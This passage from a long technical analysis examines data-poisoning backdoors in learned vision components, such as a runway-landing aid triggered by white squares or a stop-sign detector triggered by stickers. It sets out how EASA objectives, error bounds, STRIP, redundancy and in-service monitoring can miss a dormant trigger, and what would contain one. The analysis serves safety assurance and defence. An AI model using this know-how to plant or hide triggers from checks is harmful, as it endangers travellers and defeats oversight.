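Under Objective DA-03, the developer should define the ODD of the learned component. This ODD is more detailed than the operating conditions of the whole system and may include image brightness, contrast and blur from vibration. For the landing aid, the developer might add distances from 300 metres to 5 kilometres and approach angles from 2 to 4 degrees.

An approach past the white squares falls within all of these ranges. Nobody has a reason to make "objects on the grass" a parameter, and a developer who added it would still have to think of the right objects.

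EASA also asks developers to look for "inliers" at this stage. In statistics, an inlier is a wrong value that lies within the normal range. A poisoned picture is an example, because it can be sharp, well lit and taken from an ordinary approach, with only its label wrong. The objective therefore covers this kind of error, but developers still need a way to find it.

#### The data

Objective DA-04 covers data quality, including accuracy, origin, annotation and the independence of the test set. A landing aid has a big advantage over a model that reads stop signs, because the developer can use geometry to check the labels. If the developer recorded the aircraft's position for each picture and surveyors have measured the runway, a short program can calculate where the runway's corners must appear in the picture.

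From 3 kilometres away, a false shift of 300 metres moves the near end of the runway by about 0.37 degrees. In a camera with 4,000 pixels across a 60-degree view, that is about 24 pixels, far more than a careful annotator's usual error. The program could check every picture, so the attacker couldn't count on a small sample leaving out the poisoned ones. This check is probably the best chance of finding the backdoor at any stage of the process. EASA doesn't specifically ask for such a calculation, but the results would be natural evidence that the labels are accurate.

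The check works only if the developer has the pictures and position records. When data come from a contractor, a public collection or another outside source, EASA allows the developer to treat a later stage in the data's history as its "origin" if it explains how the source was managed before that stage. A developer could therefore have complete records from the day the pictures arrived but only a summary of the earlier period, when an attack at the supplier would have taken place.

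EASA also expects to relax the requirement for independent data for less critical systems, for example by allowing some overlap between training and test images. That seems reasonable for accidental errors, but it weakens the protection a separate test set gives against poisoned labels.

#### Training

Good records of the training program, its settings and its random numbers make some kinds of tampering harder, but they don't reveal a backdoor that came from the training data.

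One of EASA's suggestions for the safety assessment could lead developers away from the backdoor. EASA recommends studying the cases where a network's error is unusually high and finding out what they have in common. This is sensible for accidental weaknesses, such as errors in low sun or on wet tarmac. But if the network has learned the backdoor, its answers on the poisoned training pictures match their false labels, so those pictures have a low error and look like successes.

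#### Verification and generalisation bounds

The developer next has to show that the network will perform about as well in service as it did in development. EASA calls the error on the data at hand E_in and the error on new data E_out. The difference between them is the generalisation gap, and EASA asks for a bound on it in Objective LM-04. Developers can derive the bound from the complexity of the network or from its results on separate data.

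The second method is easy to illustrate with a standard result from statistics. Suppose the developer tests the finished network on n independent pictures that played no part in its training, and counts a picture as an error if a corner is too far off. With 95% confidence,

E_out ≤ E_test + √(ln 20 / 2n).

If n is 100,000 and the network gets 1% of the pictures wrong, the last term is about 0.39 percentage points, so the true error rate is at most about 1.39%. The developer then adds that margin to the safety calculation.

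The formula limits only the average error, so it holds for a backdoored network as well as a clean one. If the white squares never appear in normal flying, the network can be wrong on every approach that has them and still satisfy the bound. EASA warns that these errors are averages and that developers should take this into account, but the errors are still averages with the margins it suggests.

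#### Integration

Finally, the developer installs the network on the aircraft's computer and tests it again together with the software around it. Version control helps ensure that the aircraft runs the approved network. It would detect weights swapped after approval, but not a backdoor inserted earlier, because the network containing the backdoor would have the correct version number throughout the procedure.

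Software that processes a learned component's output often makes the component look safer, and EASA notes that such processing usually improves performance. For example, the landing aid might accept a runway position only if at least three of the last five pictures agree on it. If the position from each picture is wrong 1% of the time, and the errors are independent, three or more of the five will be wrong only about once in 100,000 times. But the white squares are in all five pictures and shift the estimated position by the same distance in each, so the five positions agree and the software accepts the wrong one.

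A second network may not help either. EASA wants developers who rely on redundant networks to check that the networks' errors are uncorrelated. Two networks trained on the same poisoned images could pass that check, because their ordinary errors might differ completely, and still fail together when the squares appear.

### What EASA does about the remaining risk

EASA admits that people "may not always be able to open the 'AI black box'", and that the residual risk may need separate treatment. It also says that current technology may not be good enough to meet some of EASA's objectives.

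#### A limit on criticality

EASA's simplest measure is to keep machine learning out of the most safety-critical functions for now. Aviation engineers assign development assurance levels according to how severe the effects of an error could be, from A (catastrophic) through B (hazardous) and C (major) to D (minor). EASA will initially accept supervised learning only in components that contain no level A or B items, and unsupervised learning, which works without labels, only at level D. It cites limited operational experience and a lack of accepted evidence for the hardest objectives.

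Developers can sometimes give an item a lower assurance level because an independent item backs it up, but EASA doesn't allow this for items inside a learned component. The other objectives vary in number and depth with the assurance level and the AI level, but every applicant has to do the full initial analysis, which includes safety and security.

A landing aid that can guide an airliner into the ground looks like a level A system. The developer can justify level C only by showing that something else, most obviously the pilot, would catch the aid's errors before they did much harm. The case for approval may therefore depend on how well pilots supervise the aid.

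The limit on criticality is probably EASA's most useful protection against a planted fault, because it restricts the damage even if nobody finds the fault. But the reasoning behind the limit may depend on engineers' assumption that false guidance rarely coincides with a dark night and broken runway lights, and an attacker who has planted a trigger can wait for those conditions.

#### An extra layer of protection

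The concept paper's section on safety risk mitigation covers cases where learning assurance and explanations of the network's behaviour leave too much doubt. A developer might add a monitor that compares the landing aid with satellite navigation. On the false path, the aircraft is about 16 metres too low at any distance from the runway. A good satellite receiver can detect that error even if the developer doesn't know about the white squares. The protection disappears if satellite navigation is jammed, which may be when an airline wants a camera-based aid.

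EASA allows this layer to make up for gaps in learning assurance and explainability, but not for gaps in the safety assessment or information security. A developer who has never considered poisoning therefore can't offer the satellite monitor as a substitute. This rule is good for preventing shortcuts, but it would be harmful if it discouraged developers from counting the monitor as a defence against poisoning, because the monitor may work when every scan of the network has failed. However, in its security section EASA asks for systems that fail safely under unforeseen attacks, so the monitor could also be part of the security argument.

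#### Watching the system in service

MOC SA-01-3, one of the means of compliance for the safety assessment, calls for monitoring that detects inputs outside the ODD, and for safe behaviour when they occur. EASA acknowledges that detection is much harder when the input is a picture rather than a few numbers. It suggests a detector for inputs unlike the training data, but such a detector could miss the unusual part of the picture in the landing example, which is three small white patches in a scene full of white markings.

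Two further objectives cover the period after approval. Under SA-02, the developer decides which data the aircraft must record. Under SA-03, the developer sets metrics, target values, thresholds and evaluation periods to check that the assumptions behind the design still hold. These metrics closely resemble UL 4600's safety performance indicators. Aviation authorities can already order operators to correct an unsafe condition by issuing an airworthiness directive.

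### Poisoning in the security objectives

EASA names data poisoning outright, which the public text of ISO/PAS 8800 doesn't do. Objective IS-01 asks the developer to identify security risks that affect safety, both for the system and for its data sets. The means of compliance describe three attacks:

- **Evasion:** the attacker makes an adversarial attack on an input.
- **Poisoning:** the attacker alters data to push the algorithm's behaviour in a chosen direction.
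- **Oracle attacks:** the attacker sends carefully chosen inputs and studies the answers, often to prepare something worse.

The word "backdoor" does not appear in any of the three security objectives, but the white squares fit the definition of poisoning. The definition fits less well when a supplier edits the finished weights without touching the data. IS-01 is broad enough to cover that attack, but a developer who considered only the three examples might miss it.

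Objective IS-02 requires a documented plan against the risks, and IS-03 requires evidence that the plan works. EASA suggests STRIP, for example, to verify robustness against poisoning before the network enters service. STRIP blends a picture with several unrelated ones and checks whether the network's output changes. It normally does, because the blending hides what was in the picture, but a strong trigger planted by poisoning keeps forcing the same output.

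STRIP is an existing method for detecting backdoors. It examines inputs, so it can reveal a backdoor only if one of them contains the trigger. If the developer runs it on the training pictures, it may flag the ones with white squares. If the developer buys a finished network and has only clean test pictures, STRIP will find nothing, even if the network contains a backdoor. STRIP also works best for networks that choose between categories, and the developer would have to adapt it because the landing aid's network produces coordinates. Some backdoors have been proved undetectable, so no replacement for STRIP could be guaranteed to find every backdoor.

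EASA states that no commonly recognised protection has proved effective in all cases, and that the protection of a learned component may weaken faster than that of ordinary aviation technology.

The older aviation security rules that EASA builds on focus on "intentional unauthorised electronic interaction". A developer who read them narrowly could overlook both the annotator and the white squares on the grass, because an annotator with a valid login has authorised access, at least in the usual sense, and the squares aren't electronic. The concept paper partly addresses this by treating data poisoning partly as the responsibility of the organisation, whose duties include managing staff and suppliers. An EU regulation that has applied since 16 October 2025 also sets information security requirements for approved aviation organisations.

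### Is the pilot a credible last barrier?

In good conditions, the pilot has a strong independent check, because the trigger affects the network but not the runway's lamps or the pilot's eyes. Many runways have a precision approach path indicator, a set of four lamps beside the runway that look red or white depending on the angle of view. Two red and two white lamps mean that the aircraft is on a 3-degree path, and four red ones mean that it is much too low.

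Suppose the aircraft flies at 70 metres per second and follows the false path exactly. Pilots normally aim for a point about 300 metres past the start of the runway, so the false path ends near the start of the runway. The wheels are several metres below the camera, so they would probably touch the ground before that point.

| Distance to the correct aiming point | Actual angle | What the lamps show | Time until the false path reaches the ground |
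|---|---|---|---|
| 10 km | 2.9° | Two red, two white | 139 seconds |
| 5.3 km | 2.8° | The third lamp turns red | 71 seconds |
| 1.8 km | 2.5° | The fourth lamp turns red | 21 seconds |
| 1 km | 2.1° | Four red | 10 seconds |

An alert pilot has over a minute to question the third red lamp and about 20 seconds to react to the fourth, which is enough time to go around. The attacker can make the error harder to notice by shifting the runway's apparent position only 150 metres, which leaves about 11 seconds after the fourth lamp turns red. But the aircraft would then probably still land on the runway, though barely. An alert pilot therefore also limits how large an error the attacker can cause without being noticed.

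A developer can't claim both that the aid detects what pilots miss and that pilots will reliably notice when it is wrong. The aid would be most useful where the pilot has the least other information. A large airport has lamps, radio guidance and good lighting, but a small one may have none of them, so a pilot approaching it at night has little to compare the display with. The same is true when an infrared camera detects the runway through haze and the pilot can't see it.

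Pilots also miss clear warnings. In July 2013, Asiana Airlines Flight 214 approached San Francisco in good weather, too low and too slow. US investigators found that the crew became aware of the problem at about 200 feet but didn't begin to go around until the aircraft was below 100 feet, when it was too late. The aircraft hit a seawall and three people died. The crew had misunderstood what the automatic throttle was doing rather than received false guidance, but the accident still shows how a crew that relies on automation can run out of time to correct a problem.

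EASA treats overreliance as a design problem, and Objective ET-02 rules out systems that create it. EASA considers reliance healthy if the person can still oversee the system, and tests should confirm that users can. Objective ET-08 also requires developers to assess whether pilots will lose skills and to provide training to prevent this.

The advantage of these tests over tests of the network is that the developer doesn't need to know the trigger. The developer can feed a false runway position into a flight simulator and count how many crews go around, then repeat the test at night, without lamps, or after 50 approaches on which the aid was right. The results give evidence about the barrier, whatever the cause of the false guidance.

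If 60 crews face the false guidance and all of them notice it, the developer can say with 95% confidence only that crews miss it less than about 5% of the time. For an accidental error that occurs on one landing in 100,000, a 5% miss rate would mean one dangerous landing in two million. When an attacker has laid out the squares, the same rate would mean one dangerous landing in 20. Over 20 landings, the chance that at least one crew misses the error would be about 64%. But the first crew to go around would probably report the problem and controllers would warn the next one, so the attacker may not get 20 attempts.

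The developer can therefore reasonably count on the pilot to catch the error on a clear day at a runway with working lamps, and can test that claim. At a dark airfield without lamps, the developer would need another source of position data or shouldn't count on the pilot.

### From guidance to rules

The November 2025 proposal, NPA 2025-07, begins to turn the concept paper into regulation. EASA's terms of reference, *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, base the work on Issue 2 of the paper. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reports that the proposal still focuses on Levels 1 and 2 and on systems that learn from data.

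Waller's slides, *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*, show EASA keeping several of the ethics objectives unchanged but moving overreliance to the material on human factors. That seems a better place for it, since whether a pilot can catch a false runway depends mainly on human performance.

The proposal is firmer than Issue 2 mainly in its legal form. Issue 2 contains objectives that EASA calls neither definitive nor detailed, while the proposal contains "detailed specifications" and accepted ways of meeting them. These will take full effect only when the rules for aircraft, air traffic control and other fields refer to them. The second proposal is meant to add those references.

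It is less clear whether the proposal keeps the security objectives. Unmanned Airspace lists the proposal's subjects as AI assurance, human factors and ethics, and leaves out the security assessment that Issue 2 placed beside ethics. EASA could still cover poisoning in the EU's information security regulation for aviation, which the terms of reference list among the laws EASA intends to amend.

#### The link to the AI Act

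The EU's AI Act gives EASA a reason to keep IS-01. Article 15, which sets accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity requirements for high-risk systems, calls for measures, where appropriate, to prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning. It also covers model poisoning, in which an attacker manipulates a pre-trained component used in training. The Act is more explicit than IS-01 on this point.

Article 15 of the EU AI Act doesn't apply directly to a landing aid. Article 108 requires EU lawmakers to take the Act's high-risk requirements into account when they write aviation rules on AI safety components. An aircraft maker will therefore meet Article 15 mainly through EASA's rules. If those rules mention poisoning only in general terms, the maker may have little more guidance than it does today.

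Article 15 also covers resilience against "unauthorised third parties", a term that doesn't obviously include a dishonest employee. But its passage on poisoning isn't limited to outsiders, so a careful developer would consider both outsiders and employees. Aviation could borrow from a draft European standard, prEN 18282, which is meant to add organisational and technical measures against data and model poisoning in high-risk systems.

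#### Where the work stands

The consultation on NPA 2025-07 ran somewhat longer than the three months first announced and closed in March 2026. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reports that EASA had not published its responses to the comments by 10 September. Ryan still described the second proposal as a future step.

Developers are also waiting for an industry standard from a joint working group of the standards bodies EUROCAE and SAE, which will be called ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States. In Issue 2, EASA relies on the group to fill in details such as how to define data quality. EUROCAE's *NEWSblog September 2026* (Taylor, 2026) announces consultations on four other drafts but doesn't mention ED-324, so it gives no indication of whether the standard is nearly ready. Until the standard is published, each developer has to agree many of the details with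 EASA individually.

EASA (2026) released a proposed third issue of the concept paper in June and accepted comments until 12 August. The proposal extends the paper to systems with less supervision. It adds Level 3, where the person may be somewhere else or absent, and reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error.

*When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog post on the opening chapters of the proposed issue, reports that EASA acknowledges that nobody can check every behaviour of a learning system. EASA aims instead to limit and manage the uncertainty. The admission is clearer than anything in Issue 2, and it applies equally to planted and accidental faults.

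The post also describes a "net safety benefit" rule. If a system makes flying safer overall, its developer may be able to use an assurance level one step lower, except where a failure would be catastrophic. Issue 2 allowed no such reduction inside a learned component. A landing aid might qualify by preventing many ordinary accidents. But the evidence would come from landings without white squares, so an aid with a backdoor could qualify as easily as one without.

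For flights without a person monitoring, EASA proposes "delegated oversight", in which an independent system supervises. In the landing example, that system would have to detect the red lamps or compare the aircraft's position with a satellite fix. It would be a poor substitute for the pilot if its developer trained it on the same runway pictures.

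## Can monitoring in service expose a dormant trigger?

All three texts rely on service experience to fill the gaps that verification leaves. UL 4600 uses safety performance indicators (SPIs), to which Koopman adds a count of surprises. Clause 14 of ISO/PAS 8800 covers field data, and EASA expects developers to keep checking their safety assumptions after approval. A developer can therefore launch with some doubts and expect to resolve them with service data.

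Monitoring in service works well for accidental faults. Suppose 10,000 driverless cars each cover 100 miles a day, a million miles in total. If a situation arises once in a million miles, such as a lorry carrying stop signs, some car in the fleet will meet it about once a day. The chance that at least one car meets it within three days is 95%. A human who drives 12,000 miles a year would meet it about once in 80 years, and other drivers would learn nothing from the experience. The developer can retrain the model after one car's mistake and send the new version to all 10,000.

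Monitoring can expose a dormant trigger only if someone or something detects the mistake. A car that drives past a stop sign at an empty junction doesn't crash, and its passengers may not notice. The developer will then learn of the mistake only if another source, such as a map of known signs, shows that the camera missed the sign.

### What miles without a failure prove

Suppose a fault appears at a steady rate of r per mile. The chance of driving n miles without seeing it is about e^(−rn). To find the highest rate that a clean record leaves plausible, engineers ask which r would produce such a record only 5% of the time. That gives e^(−rn) = 0.05, so rn = ln 20 ≈ 3, and with 95% confidence

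r ≤ 3/n.

| Miles without a failure | Highest plausible failure rate |
|---|---|
| 1 million | 3 per million miles |
| 10 million | 3 per 10 million miles |
| 250 million | 1.2 per 100 million miles |

The rate in the last row is close to the recent death rate on American roads, so a fleet would need about 250 million miles without a death to show, at this level of confidence, that it was no deadlier than human drivers. The 10,000 cars would drive that far in a little over eight months.

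However, they would have to run the same software throughout, because strictly speaking n resets to zero with each new version. A fleet that drives a million miles a day and gets a new model every month never collects more than about 30 million miles on any version, so its bound never falls below one failure per ten million miles. Engineers can argue that most of the old experience carries over, but they need separate evidence for that.

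Even accidental faults can persist despite monitoring a large fleet if there are enough different kinds. If 1,000 kinds of fault each caused a failure once in 100 million miles, there would be a failure every 100,000 miles on average, and fixing the first ten kinds would lower the failure rate by only 1%.

### NASA's allowance for the unknown

Before launch, engineers have no service record, so they add up the risks of the failures they know about, and the total is usually too low. *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks*, a NASA-funded paper by Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett, estimates the shortfall from the history of past programmes.

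The Space Shuttle is their main example. In 1982 a consultancy estimated the chance of losing a crew at between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000 per flight. A later reconstruction, which included what engineers learned from the Challenger and Columbia accidents, put it at about 1 in 12 for the first flight. Even a detailed assessment just before the 25th flight, on which Challenger broke up, would have given a figure about five times too low. Engineers knew before these accidents that the rubber seals could fail in the cold and that foam could damage the orbiter. They underestimated both dangers, which is why the researchers write of "underappreciated" risks as well as unknown ones.

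Other technologies have similar histories. Across 19 rocket families, 28% of the first few launches failed, compared with about 7% of all launches up to 1999. Nuclear power had three core-melt accidents in about 15,000 reactor-years, four times the rate a major US study had predicted.

From these records, Benjamin and colleagues derived a margin ratio m, which engineers can use to correct the calculated risk:

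total risk = known risk × (1 + m).

| Type of programme | Suggested m |
|---|---|
| At least 125 flights or similar cycles, with the risk now steady | 0 |
| New system built on familiar technology, with little time pressure and safety ahead of cost | about 1 |
| New technology under significant time pressure, with safety ahead of cost | about 2 |
| New technology under significant time pressure, with cost or schedule at least as important as safety | about 4 |
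| New technology under extreme time pressure, with safety well behind | up to 9 |

If a developer will accept one serious crash per ten million miles and m is 4, the known risks must add up to no more than one per 50 million miles. A company racing its rivals to market with a new kind of neural network probably belongs in one of the last two rows. The ratios are rough, because most of the data come from spaceflight and the reactor figure rests on three accidents. But engineers who leave m out are assuming it is zero, which fits the history of new systems much worse than these ratios do.

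The same data are good evidence of learning in service. For each rocket family that Benjamin's team examined, the chance of a loss halved after about 40 flights. The team attributes this to a common policy of removing each cause as soon as it became apparent. Progress can also reverse. When NASA stopped using Freon to apply foam to the Shuttle's fuel tank, more debris hit the orbiter and the estimated risk of losing the crew rose by about 80%. Changes made for environmental or commercial reasons can introduce new faults, as can routine software updates.

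A backdoor doesn't fit this pattern, because it stays hidden and engineers don't know to remove it. The ratio m describes how much organisations have overlooked by accident, and there is no reason to expect sabotage to be proportional to the known risks. A backdoored model could also receive the most favourable rating in the table, because after enough uneventful service its risk would appear steady and the suggested allowance would drop to zero.

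### Can anyone give an undiscovered failure a probability?

Wortman, Kee and Kannan (2022), in *A Note on Probability Quantification for Protective System Efficacy Analysis*, argue that some of these risks can't be quantified. Their example is from the South Texas nuclear plant, where an electrical fault shut down a reactor at full power on 18 December 1995. All 57 control rods should have dropped fully into the core, but three stopped about six steps short (a step is less than half an inch). The rods had passed their drop test after the last refuelling. Investigators eventually traced the problem to fuel assemblies of a new design, which had become prone to buckling after exposure to radiation.

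Nobody had included this failure in a risk calculation because nobody knew it could happen. The reactor stayed safely shut down because its designers had given it more control than it needed.

In the mathematical version of the argument, F_t is everything engineers know at time t, and T is the moment when an undiscovered failure first matters. X_T is 1 if the protection works at T and 0 if it doesn't. A regulator would like to know P(X_T = 0 | F_t), the probability that the protection fails at T given what engineers know at time t. Wortman, Kee and Kannan argue that this probability isn't well defined, because engineers can't recognise T from their information when it arrives.

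Taken literally, that seems too strong. Standard probability theory defines the conditional probability for any random time in the model, recognisable or not, and their model includes T. But the claim holds in practice, because nobody has the information to calculate that probability.

The conflict with the NASA work is smaller than it appears. Benjamin's team estimates the total effect of overlooked failures without describing any of them, much as an insurer can estimate how many houses will burn down next year without knowing which ones. The method works if the next programme resembles earlier ones. Wortman and colleagues recommend spare capacity and several independent layers of protection, which help whether or not the estimate is right.

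Their objection is stronger when the trigger is planted. For a buckling fuel assembly, T depends on physics, and similar plants can supply some evidence about it. With a backdoor, T is the day somebody decides to act. That person may wait until the fleet is larger or the developer has relaxed its monitoring, so the past frequency of accidents is a poor guide to T.

### When the trigger never occurs by chance

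If a trigger occurs by chance once per million miles, the probability that a fleet drives ten million miles without encountering it is e^(−10), or about 0.00005. Ten million miles with no observed failure is therefore strong evidence that the model contains no such trigger, provided the developer would have noticed a failure.

If the trigger never occurs until an attacker puts it on a sign, extra miles in service before then will not expose the backdoor any more than extra tests did. However many miles the vehicle drives without encountering the trigger, its record is equally consistent with a clean model and a backdoored one.

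Bayes' rule, which shows how evidence should change a probability, makes the difference clear. Say the developer starts with a 1 in 1,000 suspicion that the supplier planted a trigger. Ten million clean miles change the suspicion as follows:

| How often the trigger occurs by chance | Chance that a backdoored model has a clean record | Remaining suspicion |
|---|---|---|
| Once per million miles | 0.00005 | 1 in 22 million |
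| Once per 100 million miles | 0.90 | 1 in 1,100 |
| Never | 1 | 1 in 1,000 |

The bound r ≤ 3/n still holds in the last case, but only for as long as nobody is putting up stickers.

Mileage does, however, restrict the attacker's choice of trigger. The 10,000 cars drive about 365 million miles a year. For a 95% chance that none of them meets the trigger by accident in that time, an attacker needs one that occurs less than once in about seven billion miles. That rules out the delivery rider in yellow from BadDreamer and almost any ordinary traffic cone, leaving mainly triggers that somebody has to stage. A large, well-monitored fleet therefore makes the attack harder, even though it can't show that the model has no dormant trigger.

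### The cost of learning from the first activation

Once an attacker starts using the trigger, the developer's speed matters. If N vehicles are operating, each meets the trigger at a rate of r per hour, and the developer needs t hours to stop the behaviour, the expected number of activations is

N × r × t.

With 10,000 vehicles, one encounter per 1,000 vehicle-hours and a response time of 24 hours, the fleet meets the trigger 10,000 × 0.001 × 24 = 240 times during the response time. Testing would almost certainly have revealed a trigger that common, so the example describes a campaign that began after the cars went on sale. It also assumes that every vehicle runs 24 hours a day. If they run for 12, the number halves.

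| Time until the developer stops the behaviour | Expected activations |
|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 1.7 |
| 1 hour | 10 |
| 24 hours | 240 |
| 5 days | 1,200 |
| 30 days | 7,200 |

Not every activation causes a crash. If one missed stop in a hundred leads to a collision, 240 activations would cause two or three collisions. If a map makes the car stop anyway, the activations may cause no collisions, and the developer has lost only some time.

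The developer can shorten t by containing the problem before repairing it. Finding the sticker, retraining the model and getting approval for a new version might take weeks, but an order to avoid one junction, or to suspend driverless operation in one city, could reach the cars in minutes. The trigger will activate many more times if the developer waits to understand the problem before acting.

A very sensitive alarm would often go off without an attack. Suppose dirt, glare and worn paint cause one unexplained missed sign per 100,000 vehicle-hours. The fleet of 10,000 would then have between two and three a day, and no operator could suspend the service every time. An attacker who discovered such a policy could also take the whole fleet out of service with one sticker. Local measures are a better first response, with a wider shutdown if the same failure appears at several places.

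Fast responses also help less if the attacker acts everywhere at once. Someone who puts up 240 stickers overnight could cause most of the damage in the first minutes of the morning rush. The number of cars that pass a sticker before the first alarm then matters more than the length of the investigation. Only a safeguard already on board, such as the map, can protect those cars.

### Volkswagen's emissions software

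Volkswagen's diesel engine software is the best-known example of planted behaviour that approval tests missed and road measurements found. From the 2009 model year, Volkswagen sold diesel cars in the United States with software that could recognise an official emissions test from signs such as steering wheel position, speed, engine running time and air pressure. The software ran the emissions controls fully during a test but reduced their effect on the road, where the cars gave off far more nitrogen oxides, which irritate the lungs and contribute to smog.

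In spring 2013, researchers at West Virginia University put portable measuring equipment in three diesel cars and drove them on ordinary roads in California. They also drove one, a Volkswagen Passat, nearly 4,000 kilometres between Los Angeles and Seattle. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research organisation, had commissioned the work. The US limit for nitrogen oxides was 0.07 grams per mile.

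| Car | Nitrogen oxides on the road, compared with the limit |
|---|---|
| Volkswagen Jetta | 15 to 35 times as high |
| Volkswagen Passat | 5 to 20 times as high |
| BMW X5 | At or below the limit on most routes |

Both Volkswagens had met the limit in the laboratory. The researchers published their results in May 2014, but the public didn't learn the cause for another 16 months. Volkswagen blamed technical problems and unusual driving conditions, and in December 2014 it recalled cars for a software update. California's regulator tested updated cars in 2015 and still found excessive emissions. Volkswagen admitted the deception to US regulators on 3 September 2015, after they said they wouldn't approve its 2016 diesel models without an explanation. On 18 September the US Environmental Protection Agency announced the violation, which involved about 482,000 cars in the country that emitted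 up to 40 times the limit. Four days later Volkswagen said that about 11 million cars worldwide contained the software.

This case is weaker evidence for monitoring than it first appears. With a few weeks of driving, a small university team exposed a behaviour that a large company had hidden from regulators for years. The team could do so because the software misbehaved in ordinary driving and behaved well only when it detected a test, so almost any trip with the right instrument would have revealed the excess.

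| | During an approval test | In ordinary driving | When someone places the trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volkswagen's software | Low emissions | High emissions | No trigger needed |
| The sticker backdoor | The car stops | The car stops | The car drives past the sign |

A model with a dormant trigger behaves correctly in normal driving, so a team that repeated the West Virginia experiment on the camera model would drive to Seattle and back and find that the car stopped at every stop sign.

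Volkswagen's software left evidence every day because the company benefited from weaker emissions controls in normal use. Someone who wants to cause a crash needs a backdoor to act only once, so it need not leave evidence in daily use.

The case also shows that driving many miles is not enough to expose a hidden fault. Owners drove these cars for billions of miles before 2013 without exposing the software, because drivers can't see nitrogen oxides and no authority was measuring them on the road. For the camera model, an independent record of where the stop signs are would serve the same purpose as the portable equipment.

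Volkswagen's software was easier to investigate because it was conventional. Engineers had written explicit conditions for recognising a test, and researchers could find them in code extracted from the engine controllers. An investigator who suspected the camera model could not search for a trigger this way, because no one would have written its conditions as lines of code.

Finally, regulators asked the same company that had planted the behaviour to explain it. A carmaker that buys a backdoored model is a victim and has good reason to investigate. But if whoever planted the backdoor works for the carmaker, or the carmaker fears the cost of a recall, its reports may be slow or misleading.

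### What companies have to report today

Current rules for automated vehicles rely mainly on reports from companies and concentrate on crashes. In the EU, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) requires manufacturers of fully automated vehicles to notify the authorities without delay of a "critical occurrence", which is a collision with the system engaged that injures someone badly enough to need medical help, sets off an airbag or causes damage above a threshold. Manufacturers must report some other problems, such as operation outside the ODD, within one month, and must also submit a yearly report.

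In the United States, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) requires the companies named in its *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, last amended in 2025, to report the most severe crashes within five days and less severe ones monthly. A crash counts if the automated system was in use at any time in the 30 seconds before it, so the rule still applies when the system hands control back just before impact.

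The sticker attack would fall under these rules as follows:

| Event | EU regulation | US order |
|---|---|---|
| The car misses the sign and nothing happens | At most an entry in the yearly report | No report |
| The car misses the sign, crashes and injures someone | Notification without delay | Within five days if the crash is among the most severe, otherwise monthly |
| The manufacturer changes the model to fix a newly found, significant safety problem | Report within one month | No report under this order, though recall rules may apply |

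The European Commission expects manufacturers to report the regular figures as totals per hour or per kilometre. These totals would not show that many cars had missed the same sign, which is the pattern that would reveal a sticker. Authorities can ask for the underlying data, but they would first need a reason to. Cybersecurity occurrences and tampering appear only in the yearly report unless they also fall into a more urgent category. If a manufacturer discovered the stickers before anyone was hurt and classed them only as a security matter, the authorities might not hear about them for months.

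EU law has also kept most of these fleets small. Since 2022 it has capped registrations of each type of fully automated vehicle at 1,500 a year. At 100 miles a day each, 1,500 cars need about 20 days, instead of three, for a 95% chance of encountering a situation that occurs once in a million miles. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) was a step towards allowing unlimited numbers of cars that park themselves, but it did not change the reporting duties.

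Outsiders would find it hard to repeat the Volkswagen discovery with the American data. NHTSA doesn't require companies to report how many miles their vehicles drive, so nobody can calculate even the simple bound of 3/n from the public files. Companies can also ask NHTSA to keep three fields confidential: the version of the automated system, whether the car was within its ODD, and the description of what happened. A researcher who suspected one supplier's model would want those fields. The crash data for driver-assistance systems is even less complete, because many privately owned cars send little data and the manufacturer may never learn of a crash. In spring 2026 NHTSA asked for comments on extending and changing this data collection, and Consumer Reports (2026) was one of the organisations that replied.

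A new UN regulation would give monitoring a larger role. UN News (2026) reports that manufacturers will have to monitor and report on performance continuously, and Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems* adds that vehicles must record safety-relevant data on board. In GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), a record of the negotiations, Japan's representative explains that the rules rely more on safety management, the safety case and in-service monitoring than on tests with a pass mark. The regulation isn't in force yet. The United Nations (2026) sent it to participating countries on 30 July, and it will be adopted after six months unless more than a fifth of them object.

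Negotiators are already discussing amendments, some of which would help against a planted fault. GlobalAutoRegs lists an October 2026 proposal from the European Commission for an emergency recovery plan for fleet-wide failures, which would shorten the response time t. The Commission also wants leading SPIs. In a study of recorded driving with 1,402 crashes, the distance to the vehicle ahead and the time to a possible collision separated crashes from normal driving with AUCs of 0.883 and 0.832 respectively. These measures are useful warnings of ordinary crashes, but they would miss a car that runs a stop sign at an empty junction, because there is no vehicle ahead and nothing to collide with.

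Practice lags behind these plans. Connected Automated Driving's *After-deployment continuous assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (2026) describes safety assessment of automated vehicles in use as "conceptual, not yet operational".

### What monitoring can do

Monitoring can't show that a model is free of dormant triggers, but it can limit the harm once somebody uses one. A quick response requires a way to restrict the fleet remotely, staff who can make that decision at night, and a safe procedure for cars already on the road, all in place before the attack.

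Monitoring also helps investigators if each car saves its pictures whenever the camera and the map disagree. They can then compare the missed signs and look for what the signs have in common. A recorder that starts only after a crash would miss most of these cases. Kaneko's result suggests that, with enough examples, the developer might also learn the rule behind a trigger that came from poisoned labels.

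Finding a dormant trigger through monitoring will be harder in cars where a single network does everything from detecting the road to steering. According to GlobalAutoRegs' summary, Japan's paper for the October 2026 meeting warns that such systems make accidents difficult to reproduce and their root causes difficult to find. A car with a separate sign detector can at least record that it detected no stop sign, whereas with a single network investigators may know only that the car didn't brake.

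Monitoring can also catch an attacker who chose a trigger that is too common, and sometimes one who tests the trigger before the attack. An attacker may want to test it because developers retrain their models often, so a backdoor planted two years ago may no longer work. The simplest test is to put up a sticker and watch a car go past. If the car compares its camera images with a map, the test leaves a record, and the developer may find the sticker before the real attack. An attacker who owns one of the cars can avoid this by testing on private land with a home-made stop sign, which won't be on any map.

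## Can limiting where the system operates contain a dormant trigger?

Monitoring in service can't protect the first cars that encounter a trigger. An operational design domain (ODD), which limits the conditions a car may drive in, might protect them because its limits apply before anything has gone wrong. If a car never drives in snow, for example, a fault that appears only in snow can't affect it. But these limits contain a dormant trigger only if the trigger, or something else the attack needs, falls outside the permitted conditions, and a sticker on a stop sign is usually within them.

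### How a vehicle detects that it has left its ODD

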